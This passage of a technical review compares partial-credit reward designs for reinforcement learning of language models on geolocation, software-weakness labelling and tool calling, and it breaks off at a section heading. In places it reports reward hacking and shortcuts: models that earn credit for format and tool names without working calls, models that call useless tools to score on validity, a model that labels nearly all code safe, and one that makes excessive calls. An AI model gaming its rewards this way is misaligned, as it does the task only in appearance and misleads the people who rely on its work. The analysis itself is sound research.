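Places also form a hierarchy, since a city lies in a province or state, which lies in a country. In *GeoVista*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to name the city where a photograph was taken, once with partial credit for the correct province or country and once with credit only for the correct city. The model named 72.7% of the cities correctly with partial credit and 68.7% without it. This gain of about 4 points needs explaining, because partial credit made almost no difference at the finest level for patents and did slightly worse for billing codes.

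GeoVista starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same base model used for the bird comparisons. It can enlarge part of an image and search the web, so it might zoom in on a shop sign, search for the name and revise its first guess. It can take at most six turns before answering.

### What each level earns

A correct city earns 4 points. If the city is wrong, a correct province or state earns 2 points and a correct country alone earns 1. A wrong country earns nothing. For a photograph of Los Angeles, "San Francisco" earns 2 points because the state is right.

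A country-only answer earns 25% of the maximum, while a patent code with only the section right earns 16%. The middle levels are almost equal, at 50% for the province and 52% for the patent class.

Wang and colleagues set the rewards for a correct city, province and country at β², β and 1, with β = 2. They wanted to avoid excessive gaps between the rewards if β was too large, and nearly equal rewards if it was too small. They call 2 an empirical compromise, but they tried no other value because each run costs a lot in search fees and computing. As fractions of the city reward, the province reward is 1/β and the country reward is 1/β², so a very large β approaches a city-only reward, and β = 1 would make all three rewards equal.

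GeoVista uses standard GRPO, so the choice of β has no effect in groups with only two different scores, such as those where some rollouts get only the country right and the rest get nothing right.

### The gain is at city level

Training began with SFT on about 2,000 worked examples, followed by GRPO on 12,000 images in batches of 64. The city-only version had the same SFT stage and training settings. The benchmark contains street-view panoramas, ordinary photos and satellite images. It excludes famous landmarks and images with no useful clues. The table gives the share of cities each version named correctly. The overall figures for the two middle rows combine the three image types.

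| Version | Panoramas | Photos | Satellite images | All | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.2% | 44.7% | 16.1% | 32.6% | 2,210 km |
| SFT only | 54.9% | 57.2% | 29.7% | 53.3% | 11.17 km |
| SFT and GRPO, city-only reward | 75.0% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 68.7% | 4.11 km |
| SFT and GRPO, partial credit | 79.5% | 72.3% | 44.9% | 72.7% | 2.35 km |

The scores are consistent with a test set of 512 panoramas, 512 photos and 118 satellite images. With partial credit, the model named the correct city for 23 more panoramas, 17 more photos and 5 more satellite images, or 45 more of the 1,142 images.

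The partial-credit model named 92.6% of countries and 79.6% of provinces correctly, but Wang and colleagues don't report these scores for the city-only model, so it is unknown whether partial credit helped even more at these coarser levels. The smaller median error is also hard to interpret, because neither reward depends on precision within a city. Both models name the right city well over half the time, so the median error probably comes from an answer with the right city, and it can shrink simply because more answers name the right city.

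The choice of test images probably does not explain the whole gain. Even if the two versions' mistakes were unrelated, the standard error of the gap would be about 1.9 points, half the gap itself. But Wang and colleagues report only one training run for each reward, so variation between runs could also explain the gain. Live web search adds some variation too, since the same query can return different pages on different days.

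Wang and colleagues' chart shows that the city-only model also made fewer tool calls, so some of the gain from partial credit may come from more searching. Partial credit could encourage this by rewarding a search that finds the right province but not the city.

In its ICML 2026 abstract, *GeoVista* attributes fewer tool-call errors and more targeted searches to the partial-credit method. The 2025 version also reports that errors fell during GRPO. It explains that a failed call wastes a turn and so makes a correct answer less likely, but this would apply equally to a city-only reward.

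### Why photographs might differ from patents

A shortage of correct answers doesn't obviously explain the gain. GeoVista already named 53% of the cities correctly after SFT, and the patent model named 46% of the subclasses correctly before GRPO. At those rates, most groups should contain both right and wrong answers, unless some images are much harder than others. That may well be the case, since a readable street sign can identify the city and a plain suburban road may never do so. If a shortage of correct answers did explain the gain, satellite images should have gained the most, because they were the hardest type. They gained about as much as the others, but five images are too few to tell.

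Another possible explanation is the structure of the benchmark. Its images come from 66 countries but only 108 cities, fewer than two per country on average, so a model that recognises the country has few cities left to choose from. The patent benchmark has 500 subclasses in 8 sections, so a model that identifies the correct section must still choose among more than 60 subclasses on average.

The length of training may also matter. When Wang and colleagues trained on 1,500, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 images, accuracy on panoramas rose with each increase. The model had probably not reached its limit at 12,000, so partial credit may have made it learn faster without raising its eventual accuracy. Longer runs with each reward would show whether partial credit raises that limit too.

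### Rewards that require the right country

Other developers use a gated reward, which counts one part of an answer only if a more important part is correct. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Recognition through Reasoning*, trained a model called GLOBE to name a country and a city with the reward

R = C × (α × T + 1 − α)

where C is 1 if the country is correct and 0 otherwise, and T is the same for the city. A wrong country earns 0, the right country with the wrong city earns 1 − α, and a fully correct answer earns 1. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HoloGeo*, use the same formula with α = 0.8, so the country alone earns 0.2. Their model is meant to rely less on misleading landmarks, such as the copy of the Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas.

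The gate in this formula seldom matters. An answer that names the correct city normally names the correct country too, so the scores are the same as for an ordinary partial-credit reward with a weight of 0.2 on the country and 0.8 on the city. The exceptions are cities that share a name. For a photograph of Birmingham in England, "Birmingham, United States" matches the city's name but scores 0.

Li and colleagues expect a model trained with this reward to learn to identify countries before cities. But GLOBE's version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a small credit for the country produces only a small update.

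In HoloGeo, a well-argued answer that names the wrong country can outscore a poorly argued one that names the right country. The total reward multiplies the location reward by 1.2, so the right country adds 0.24. The model can also earn up to 0.3 for pointing to the relevant parts of the image and up to 0.5 from a second model, which judges the reasoning and is told to ignore whether the final place is correct.

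The gate does more in Geo-ADAPT, a model that adjusts the length of its reasoning to how easily an image can be located. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Locatability-Guided Adaptive Reasoning for Image Geo-Localization with Vision-Language Models*, ask it for a country, a city and coordinates. The reward combines all three:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong country | 0 |
| Right country, wrong city | 0.3 × D |
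| Right country and city | 0.3 + 0.7 × D |

D is exp(−d/100), where d is the distance in kilometres between the predicted and true coordinates. It is 1 for a perfect answer, 0.61 at 50 km and 0.05 at 300 km. In one printed example, Geo-ADAPT outputs the correct city, Tampa, but its coordinates are about 42 km from the recorded ones. That answer would score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.66, or about 0.76.

None of the three studies compares its reward with a city-only version or removes the gate. Their ablations remove the whole location reward:

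| Model and test | City accuracy with the location reward | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBE, city named correctly | 53.2% | 49.1% |
| HoloGeo, within 25 km | 47.3% | 41.4% |
| Geo-ADAPT, city named correctly | 55.8% | 51.4% |

As expected, rewarding correct locations improves location accuracy. The HoloGeo test has only 237 images, so its gain amounts to 14 photographs. Geo-ADAPT's second stage of GRPO uses only the location reward, so removing that reward apparently removes the whole stage. Of the four models, only GeoVista has an ablation that isolates credit for the higher levels.

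### A guess just across the border

Zhou and colleagues show a photograph of a medieval fortress above a river in Khotyn, Ukraine. Two other models placed it in Moldova, whose border is nearby. Suppose one of them had named the Moldovan town of Briceni, roughly 50 km from Khotyn. The Ukrainian city of Chernivtsi, in the same province as Khotyn, is about as far away in the other direction. Kharkiv is also in Ukraine, but about 725 km from Khotyn.

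The table gives each guess's reward as a share of the maximum, assuming the coordinates match the named town. The last column uses Yu and colleagues' distance term D alone, with no gate.

| Guess | GeoVista | HoloGeo's location reward | Geo-ADAPT | Distance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khotyn, Ukraine | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chernivtsi, Ukraine | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Kharkiv, Ukraine | 0.25 | 0.2 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
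| Briceni, Moldova | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.61 |

Under the first two rewards, a guess of Kharkiv scores higher than a guess of Briceni, although Kharkiv is more than ten times as far from the fortress. Distance credit scores Briceni above Kharkiv and gives Briceni and Chernivtsi similar scores. Geo-ADAPT's reward gives credit for nearness only if the guess is in the correct country.

The better reward depends on how the location will be used. A rescue team would rather start from Briceni, which is closer, than from Kharkiv, while a court deciding which country's law applies would prefer Kharkiv because it is in the right country.

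The training rewards can also score an answer differently from the benchmarks. GLOBE, HoloGeo and Geo-ADAPT report results on benchmarks that count an answer within 200 km as the right region and one within 750 km as the right country. Briceni would count as correct at both levels on those benchmarks, even though it earned no location reward in training.

### Distance instead of levels

Some developers base the reward on distance instead of administrative borders. *Vision-Language Reasoning for Geolocalization* (2026) describes a reward that falls smoothly with the distance between the predicted and true coordinates, up to a cap of 20,000 km, roughly the greatest possible distance between two points on Earth. A format reward requires the answer to contain exactly one readable pair of coordinates.

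Other papers divide the distance into steps. *Thinking with Map* (2026), which trains a model to use map tools, assigns a different reward to each range of distances, with 500 m as a fine level and 25 km as the city level. *REVERSE* (2026) uses thresholds of 1, 25, 200, 750 and 2,500 km, alongside rewards for format and tool use. These steps restore a hierarchy, but its levels are circles around the true location, so borders don't affect the reward.

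A smooth reward almost always produces mixed groups, because two guesses rarely have exactly the same error. But many of those differences mean little. If every rollout is on the wrong continent, some 9,000 km away and others 9,100 km, standard GRPO gives the nearer ones a full-sized positive advantage for what is probably luck. A stepped reward gives all of these guesses the same score, so the group provides no signal.

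Distance credit can also encourage hedging. Suppose a photograph has a 35% chance of coming from Chernivtsi, a 35% chance of coming from Briceni and a 30% chance of coming from Khotyn, which lies between them. Chernivtsi and Briceni are about 85 km apart. With the distance term D as the whole reward, the averages are:

- Khotyn: 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.61, or about 0.73
- Chernivtsi or Briceni: 0.35 + 0.30 × 0.61 + 0.35 × 0.43, or about 0.68

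Under this distance reward, the best answer is Khotyn, the least likely of the three places. Under GeoVista's reward, the best answer would be Chernivtsi, which averages 0.35 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.50, because Khotyn is in the same province and Briceni isn't. As with labels in a tree, a place with a probability of at least one half is always the best answer under the distance reward.

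## Software weakness categories: labels at varying depth

The correct labels for patents and photographs were at a fixed level, such as the subclass or the city. In the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software security flaws, the correct label can be at any level. A model can therefore give an answer that is true but vague, and developers have to decide how much to reward it.

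MITRE, the US non-profit organisation that maintains the catalogue, lists over 900 weaknesses of four types: pillar, class, base and variant. Pillars are the most abstract, and variants usually concern a particular language or technology. CWE-89, SQL injection, is a base weakness. It occurs when a program builds a database query from text a user typed, without neutralising characters that have a special meaning in the query language. In an example in MITRE's *CWE-89*, an attacker types a condition that is always true, and the database returns every item instead of only their own.

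CWE-89, SQL injection, falls under CWE-943, which covers data queries of any kind, CWE-74, which covers injection in general, and the pillar CWE-707, improper neutralization. CWE-564, SQL injection through the Java library Hibernate, is below CWE-89. A model that labels a SQL injection CWE-707 is right, but the label gives a programmer little idea of what to repair. MITRE's *CWE-707* discourages labelling real flaws with this pillar and recommends its descendants. A label can also be too specific, and GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* reproduces MITRE's advice not to force a flaw into a lower-level category that doesn't fit.

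### The ALPHA penalty

Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *Adaptive Hierarchical Evaluation of LLMs and SAST tools for CWE Prediction*, score answers with a penalty called ALPHA. They treat the catalogue as a graph with 944 weaknesses and 1,153 links. A tree of that size would have only 943 links, so some weaknesses have more than one parent. The penalty is

P = d × α

where d is the number of steps on the shortest path between the answer and the correct label. The factor α is 2.0 if the answer is too general, 1.8 if it is in another branch, and between 1.1 and 1.8 if it is too specific. In the last case the formula is

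α = 1.8 − 0.7 × δ/Δ

where δ is the number of levels below the correct label, and Δ is the largest such number for any weakness of the same type. An overly specific answer therefore costs less when the correct label is broad and leaves more room for detail. An invalid code counts as seven steps with a factor of 2.5, for a penalty of 17.5.

If the correct label is CWE-89 and the model answers CWE-707, the answer is three steps too high, on a path through CWE-943 and CWE-74. The penalty is therefore 3 × 2.0 = 6.0. The table uses this path, but MITRE also has a simplified view that places CWE-89 directly under CWE-74. If the graph includes that link, the distance is two steps and the penalty is 4.0. Adnan and Kuhn use CWE-89 and CWE-707 to illustrate a vague answer but don't give the distance between them.

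| Answer (correct: CWE-89) | Relation to the correct label | Steps | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-89 | same | 0 | 0 |
| CWE-564 | child | 1 | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| CWE-943 | parent | 1 | 2.0 |
| Another child of CWE-943 | sibling | 2 | 3.6 |
| CWE-707 | pillar | 3 | 6.0 |
| Invalid code | none | 7 | 17.5 |

The penalty is lower for a sibling, which is false, than for CWE-707, which is true. This is reasonable if the label is meant to guide a repair, since a sibling at least points to how the program builds its queries.

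### When a vague answer is the best bet

Adnan and Kuhn predicted that a model trained on this penalty would prefer the specific answer when it was unsure whether a general label or its child was correct. The arithmetic supports this, since if CWE-943 and its child CWE-89 are equally likely to be correct, the average penalty is 1.0 for answering CWE-943 and at most 0.9 for answering CWE-89.

The preference reverses when a model is unsure which of several children is correct. Suppose the flaw certainly belongs to one of four children of CWE-943, each with a probability of 25%. Naming any one of them brings an average penalty of 0.75 × 3.6 = 2.7, while naming CWE-943 always brings a penalty of 2.0. CWE-943 is then the best answer, even though it can't be an exact match and would earn nothing under an exact-match reward. This hedge moves up the hierarchy, whereas the one in the DNA patent example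 moved to another branch.

In general, a child with probability q is a better answer than the parent if 3.6 × (1 − q) is less than 2.0, which means q is above 4/9, or about 44%. If the penalty were just the number of steps, the threshold would be one half, as in the result Plaud and colleagues restate. The extra factor for vague answers therefore discourages this hedging only slightly.

Standard GRPO removes even that effect in groups that contain only the parent and one child. The size of the gap doesn't matter in those groups, so the threshold is again one half.

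Unlike the patent models' hedged answers, a vague label at least shows the user that the model is unsure.

### Three ways to train on the penalty

*From Evaluation to Optimisation* (Adnan, Srun and Kuhn, July 2026) tested ALPHA as a training signal for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a programming model. The main training set, SecurityEval, has 121 Python functions in 69 categories across all four levels of abstraction. The test set, SVEN, has 342 Python functions in only four categories, all at the base level. SQL injection makes up 54% of SVEN but appears only twice in SecurityEval, so the test measures how well training carries over to very different data.

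The first method was SFT on explanations and labels from a 32-billion-parameter model of the same family. It used the penalty only to score the results.

The second method added a classifier that assigns a probability to each of the 69 training categories. Its loss, which training tries to reduce, was

L = L_CE + 3 × L_ALPHA

L_CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and L_ALPHA is the average penalty under the classifier's probabilities, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the correct category has probability p, cross-entropy pushes its score up with strength 1 − p, while L_ALPHA pushes it up with strength p × L_ALPHA. The penalty therefore helps least when the classifier is confidently wrong. For example, with p = 0.01 and L_ALPHA = 0.5, the strengths are 0.99 for cross-entropy and 0.005 for the penalty.

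The third method was GRPO with the reward

R = 1 − P/P_max

where P_max is the largest possible penalty. The model could name any category, including those missing from the training data. Adnan and colleagues argue that GRPO avoids the classifier's weakness because a correct answer with a low probability gets a large update once the model samples it. But an answer with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups of eight. Without the division by the standard deviation, the rarity and the larger update would cancel out on average, leaving the same weak push as L_ALPHA. The division does favour rare successes, but the free choice of categories may matter more.

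### Better scores, but no exact-match run

The table shows the total penalty on SVEN and the average per function; lower is better. The classifier rows use the version that averages the model's internal signals over the whole input.

| Model | Total penalty | Per function |
|---|---|---|
| 7B model, untrained | 753.2 | 2.2 |
| Classifier, cross-entropy only | 3,063.1 | 9.0 |
| Classifier, with ALPHA | 2,799.2 | 8.2 |
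| GRPO on SecurityEval | 690.6 | 2.0 |
| GRPO, best run | 543.1 | 1.6 |
| 32B model, untrained | 574.7 | 1.7 |

The classifier worked on data like its training set. On 36 held-out SecurityEval functions, its penalty was 145.2 with cross-entropy alone and 141.6 with ALPHA, compared with 230.7 for the untrained model. The difference between the two versions is too small to interpret. On SVEN, both the classifier and SFT did far worse than the untrained model. GRPO also failed when it started from the SFT model, with a penalty of 1,450.5. Starting from SFT hurt performance here, probably because the drift penalty kept the policy close to a model that had already learned the wrong behavior.

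The best GRPO run added examples from CVEfixes, a larger collection of real flaws, but only in categories that SecurityEval also contains. It used groups of 16 and a weak drift penalty. Its penalty on SVEN was 27.9% lower than the untrained model's, but Adnan and colleagues chose its settings and stopping point by their SVEN scores. One more pass through the data raised the SVEN penalty to 642.1. The run on SecurityEval alone, with default settings, gives a fairer estimate of the improvement, 8.3%.

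Adnan and colleagues support the gain with two statistical tests. The first compares repeated answers from the best model with repeated answers from the untrained one (p = 0.005), so it doesn't measure how much the result would differ with another training run. The second is based on all six GRPO setups that started from the untrained model having improved. That count leaves out a seventh, trained on unfiltered CVEfixes data, whose penalty rose to 1,763.0.

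The more serious gap is that the study didn't include a GRPO run with an exact-match reward, as the paper acknowledges. The study therefore can't show that partial credit caused the improvement, because GRPO might have achieved the same result with that reward.

The total penalty also doesn't show how the answers changed. The best run reduced it by 210 points, the penalty for twelve invalid codes. If the untrained model gave invalid codes for twelve of the 342 functions, learning to label those correctly would account for the entire gain, even if the other wrong answers got no closer to the correct labels.

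The results also don't show whether the model became more or less vague. Every correct label in SVEN is a base weakness, so a pillar or class is never an exact match. SecurityEval has labels at a mixture of levels, so it would better test whether a model had learned how specific to be, but Adnan and colleagues didn't test the GRPO models on held-out SecurityEval functions. Counting the answers that were too general before and after training would directly test the predicted preference for specific labels.

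### Full credit for a neighbouring category

Another option is to count a slightly vague answer as fully correct. Li, Yu and Wang (*From SFT to RL*, February 2026) did this in one of four rewards for training Qwen3-4B to find flaws in C and C++ code. They paired each vulnerable function with its repaired version, so half of the samples no longer contain the flaw.

| Reward | Scoring |
|---|---|
| Verdict | +1 for correctly calling the code vulnerable or safe, otherwise −1 |
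| Category | +1 for the correct category or its direct parent or child, otherwise −1 |
| Root cause | +1 if a second model judges that the explanation fits the known flaw, otherwise −1 |
| Checklist | −0.4 for the wrong type of flaw; for the right type, 0.4 plus up to 0.6 for location and explanation |

For example, CWE-416 is use after free, in which a program uses memory it has already released. Its parent, CWE-825, earns full credit, but a more distant ancestor such as CWE-119 counts as wrong. This rule can favour vague answers more strongly than ALPHA does. Suppose a flaw is either CWE-416 or CWE-415 (double free), which has the same parent, and a model's guess between them is right half the time. CWE-825 would always earn +1. ALPHA would penalise CWE-825 by 2.0 and a specific guess by 1.8 on average.

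With the category reward, the model learned a different shortcut. It called nearly all code safe, which made its performance fall sharply. Li and colleagues explain that recognising safe code is much easier than naming the right type of flaw. Suppose the model assigns a 60% chance that a function is vulnerable, and it would name an acceptable category in half of those cases. If naming a flaw in repaired code scores −1, "safe" is right 40% of the time and naming a flaw only 30%. Credit for the parent makes a match more likely, but evidently not by enough to prevent this. Since the model mostly stopped naming flaws, the run can't show whether it would otherwise have drifted towards parent categories.

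The verdict reward also left the model worse than it was after SFT. The other two rewards raised the main score, which is the share of paired answers that identify the flaw in the vulnerable version and recognise that it is gone from the repaired one. The score rose from 15.0% after SFT to 18.9% with the root-cause reward and 21.1% with the checklist.

These gains don't show that credit for higher levels of a hierarchy helps. The root-cause reward is all-or-nothing and checks the explanation instead of the category. The checklist reward is gated and gives partial credit for the explanation, but it also gives the judge specific instructions for each sample, so either the partial credit or the instructions could explain its higher score. Li and colleagues also had no run that required the exact category, so the effect of accepting neighbouring categories is unknown.

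*VULPO* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, found the same collapse and partly remedied it by giving vulnerable samples more weight than repaired ones. With a gated reward for verdict, location and explanation, this weighting raised the main score from 19.9% to 20.6%. The weight multiplies the advantages. If it multiplied the rewards, standard GRPO would cancel it, because all the rollouts in a group are for the same sample. The team did not test the weighting with the category reward.

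The category a model names can also be a poor measure of whether it understands a flaw. In *From SFT to RL*, Li and colleagues examined 138 answers in which Qwen3-4B correctly called code vulnerable. Only 16 named an acceptable category, and nine of those gave the wrong root cause. Of the 122 answers with an unacceptable category, about eight identified the right root cause. The grading rule already accepted direct parents and children of the correct category, so giving credit for nearby labels would not necessarily have rewarded those eight.

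## Tool calls: credit for the name, the parameters and the values

Language models often work by calling tools, such as a web search, a calculator or a booking system. A tool call has no levels like those of a patent code, but it too can be partly right, and a program can check each part. Suppose a user asks which flights go from Oslo to Rome on 14 March. The correct call is

`search_flights(from="Oslo", to="Rome", date="14 March")`

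Here `search_flights` is the function name, `from`, `to` and `date` are the parameter names, and the quoted strings are the parameter values. A call with "15 March" has one wrong value and would run without an error but return the wrong flights.

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, made the strongest early case for giving such a call partial credit. They trained three small models with four rewards, ranging from very detailed to all-or-nothing, and every model scored best overall with the most detailed one. Later results are mixed on whether this kind of credit works better than an exact-match reward.

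### Scoring one call four ways

The main reward in *ToolRL* adds three scores. The name score is the number of tool names that the model's calls and the correct calls share, divided by the number of different names in either. Parameter names are scored the same way for each correct call, and each correct value earns one point. A single call with three parameters can earn up to 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 points, and the call for 15 March earns 4. *ToolRL* then rescales the total to run from −3 to 3, so the 15 March call gets 6 × 4/5 − 3 = 1.8. It adds 1 if the output has the required format.

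Qian and colleagues compared this original reward with three stricter ones:

- The fine-grained reward gives points for tool names and parameter names only when they match exactly, but still counts each value separately.
- The intermediate reward gives one point for the tool names and one point for each call whose parameters are all correct, names and values alike.
- The coarse reward gives credit only if everything is correct.

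The table shows the share of the maximum reward that each of three wrong calls would earn. It leaves out the format point and assumes that each version divides by its own maximum. In the last column, the model calls `book_flight`, which buys a ticket, with the correct cities and date.

| Reward | Wrong date | Date left out | Wrong tool, same arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
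| Fine-grained | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Intermediate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Coarse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Larger gains for weaker models

Qian and colleagues trained the models with GRPO, without SFT first, on 4,000 examples with four rollouts each. They tested the models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a common benchmark for tool use. The table gives the overall accuracy.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
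|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.2% | 53.0% | 44.1% |
| Fine-grained | 40.7% | 52.1% | 39.8% |
| Intermediate | 37.7% | 51.4% | 38.6% |
| Coarse | 36.7% | 51.4% | 36.0% |

They conclude that finer credit gives a richer learning signal, and that coarse rewards can slow training and lower the final performance.

The sizes of the gains fit this explanation. Before training, the smaller Qwen model and Llama made correct calls in 16% and 17% of BFCL's synthetic test cases, and the larger Qwen model in 43%. If the training prompts were about as hard as these test cases, and all equally hard, an exact-match reward would produce mixed groups for 50%, 53% and 86% of prompts, respectively. The two models with fewer estimated mixed groups gained 8 to 10 points from partial credit, and the larger Qwen model gained less than 2.

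BFCL gives no partial credit within a test case, so near misses don't raise these accuracies. The training curves in *ToolRL*, however, plot the reward each model was trained on. Qian and colleagues point out that the coarser rewards stayed lower during training, but this would happen even if all the models made identical calls, since a stricter reward gives fewer points for the same mistakes.

The overall accuracy also combines several skills, including declining to call a tool when none fits. The next table separates that skill from making correct calls in the synthetic cases. Each cell gives the original reward first and the coarse reward second.

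| Model | Correct calls | Correctly made no call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78.0% / 76.4% | 56.4% / 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.6% / 79.5% | 84.9% / 77.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.4% / 52.0% | 62.2% / 61.9% |

Llama learned to make better calls with partial credit. The smaller Qwen model made almost equally good calls with either reward, and the main difference was how often it called a tool when it shouldn't have. Qian and colleagues note that training did not explicitly cover when to avoid calling a tool. When they kept all the partial credit but shrank its range to between −1 and 1, the same model's score for correctly making no call fell to 16.4%. Its low score on this skill with the coarse reward may therefore have little to do with partial credit. Each figure is a single reported result, with no measure of variation between training runs.

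### An exact-match reward does better at 7B

A month later, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion with Qwen2.5-7B in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*. Their main reward is 1 if the format, the tool name and every argument are correct, and 0 otherwise. They compared it with versions that gave 0.2 for the right format, or 0.2 for the format and another 0.2 for the right tool name. BFCL's "Live" test cases come from real use.

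| Reward | Synthetic cases | Live cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 89.3% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Credit for format | 87.8% | 79.6% | 83.7% |
| Credit for format and tool name | 88.5% | 76.6% | 82.6% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to reward hacking, where the model earns credit for format and names without producing a working call. The accuracies alone can't confirm this.

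The two studies tested different kinds of partial credit. Zhang and colleagues' version with credit for the name would give 0.4 to the call for 15 March and also to a call to `search_flights` with every value wrong. The remaining mistakes are in the values, but correcting only some of them earns nothing more. Under the reward in *ToolRL*, each corrected value raises the score. The 7B model was also stronger to begin with, so more of its groups probably contained a correct call already.

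Additive credit has remained in use for much larger models. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters using a reward that, like ToolRL's, adds up credit for matching tool names, parameter names and values.

*ToolRL* also claims that GRPO with this reward beats SFT by 15%. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, tested this more broadly, on six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Their GRPO reward weighted the format at 0.2, the tool name at 0.3 and the arguments at 0.5, with credit for partly correct arguments. For SFT they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. SFT had the highest exact-match accuracy in 15 of 18 comparisons where the training and test data came from the same dataset. Where the datasets differed, GRPO was best in 29 of 54 comparisons,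 but its average lead over SFT was less than one point. They did not run GRPO with an exact-match reward, so it is unclear whether partial credit helped or hurt GRPO.

### Credit leakage

The `book_flight` call shows a weakness of plain addition. It earns 80% of the points under ToolRL's printed formula, the same as a search with the wrong date, even though it would spend the user's money. In *MATCH*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) call this problem credit leakage, meaning that arguments that match the correct ones earn reward even when they belong to the wrong tool. This can easily happen because many tools take a city, a date or a name.

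The parts of a tool call are separate, unlike the levels of a patent code, so a developer has to decide which parts depend on others.

Liu and colleagues use a gated reward. For a single call, it is

- 0, if the tool name is wrong
- 0.4 + 0.3 × K + 0.3 × K × V, if the tool name is right

where K is 1 if the call has exactly the right parameter names and V is 1 if all the values are right too. Otherwise they are 0. The search for 15 March earns 0.7, the search without a date earns 0.4, and `book_flight` earns nothing. A small separate term rewards the correct format.

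The gated reward can provide a training signal when the additive reward provides none. Suppose two of four rollouts search for 15 March and the other two call `book_flight` with the correct arguments. All four get the same additive score, so every advantage is zero. With the gated reward, the searches have an advantage of +1 and the bookings have an advantage of −1.

*ToolSample* (2025) had already used a milder gate, which gave credit for parameter names only if the tool name was correct.

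### How much of the gain comes from the gate?

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same 4,000 examples as ToolRL. They also used a curriculum, which selects examples near the model's current ability along with some harder ones. The table compares three rewards, with and without the curriculum, on BFCL and on API-Bank, a benchmark of tool use in dialogues.

| Training examples | Reward | API-Bank | BFCL |
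|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum | Gated | 72.2% | 62.9% |
| Curriculum | Additive (ToolRL) | 65.3% | 60.1% |
| Curriculum | Exact match | 64.8% | 57.4% |
| All examples | Gated | 66.7% | 59.6% |
| All examples | Additive (ToolRL) | 64.3% | 57.7% |
| All examples | Exact match | 60.5% | 53.9% |

The gated reward did best in every comparison. On API-Bank, its lead over the additive reward was 6.9 points with the curriculum and 2.4 without it. The scores are consistent with a test set of 597 cases, for which the standard error of a gap is roughly 2 points, so the smaller lead could easily be chance. The curriculum may amplify the effect because it uses the rewards to estimate how hard each example is, and a reward that gives unearned credit would make some examples look easier than they are.

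However, the comparison doesn't isolate the gate. The additive reward counts each value separately, while the gated one requires all of them to be right. The tool name is also worth 40% of the gated score, compared with 20% of the additive score for a call with three parameters. Liu and colleagues varied the weights, and API-Bank accuracy stayed between 69.3% and 72.5% even when the name was worth only 20%, so the extra weight on the name doesn't explain the lead. Adding the same three checks without the gate would show how much the gate contributes.

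They also removed the later checks. With credit only for the tool name, the model reached 64.2% on API-Bank, almost the same as with the exact-match reward. Adding credit for the parameter names raised this to 69.5%, and the full reward, which also credits the values, raised it to 72.2%. Since the name-only reward didn't depend on the arguments, the model must already have been fairly good at filling them in.

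The additive reward beat exact match in all four comparisons here, but Zhang and colleagues found exact match better for the same base model. They trained on about 70,000 examples instead of 4,000 and gave no credit for individual arguments. Either difference could explain the opposite result, but neither study tested them separately.

### The tool-name bonus in multi-step tasks

Many requests need several calls in a particular order. To cancel a trip, for example, a model might have to find the booking, cancel it and then request the refund. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, trained models on such tasks with 20 simulated services, including a bank, a calendar and a travel agency. Their reward has five parts:

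| Part | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | whether each call names a real tool, has the required parameters and runs | 0.5 |
| Coverage | the share of required steps completed in the right order | 0.5 |
| Tool-name bonus | the share of the model's calls that use a tool from the correct solution | 0.2 |
| Efficiency | a penalty for too many calls | 0.15 |
| Argument values | the share of correct values in matching calls | 0.1 |

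The bonus addressed a bottleneck early in training by rewarding models for choosing a relevant tool even when they could not yet complete the step. A model can score well on validity with any call that runs, even to a useless tool, and in pilot runs the models soon did. Coverage requires the right tool with the right parameter names, after any steps it depends on. The models rarely managed this at first, so coverage gave them too little to learn from.

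Abdelaziz and colleagues report that removing the bonus lowered scores by a total of about 9 points across three benchmarks, an average of about 3 points each. The result comes from one model, Qwen3-4B. The last row of the table shows a separate experiment in which they kept the full reward but used a different language model to generate the training data.

| Training | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
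|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| Without the tool-name bonus | 23.0 | 27.8 | 75.8 |
| Full reward, different data generator | 22.6 | 29.0 | 76.8 |

Changing the data generator lowered the BFCL score by 6.4 points, slightly more than the 6.0 points lost by removing the bonus. Abdelaziz and colleagues acknowledge the 6.4-point drop but describe the results with the two generators as within noise. If a difference of that size can be noise, the loss from removing the bonus could also be noise. The explanation of the bottleneck is plausible, but repeated runs are needed to confirm how much the bonus helps.

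The bonus does not reward precise arguments, and the other terms reward them only slightly. If the flight search were one of these tasks, the call for 15 March would get full marks for validity, coverage and the name, and two thirds of the marks for values, for a total of 1.27 out of 1.30.

Rewards for multi-step tasks also need to discourage unnecessary calls. On a chemistry task, *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) tested a reward for the share of required calls that the model made, with no penalty for extra calls. The model made 18.33 calls per question, while the correct solutions needed 3.15 on average, and it usually reached the call limit before it answered. Adding a term for precision, the share of the model's calls that were needed, prevented this.

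### Normalizing each reward separately

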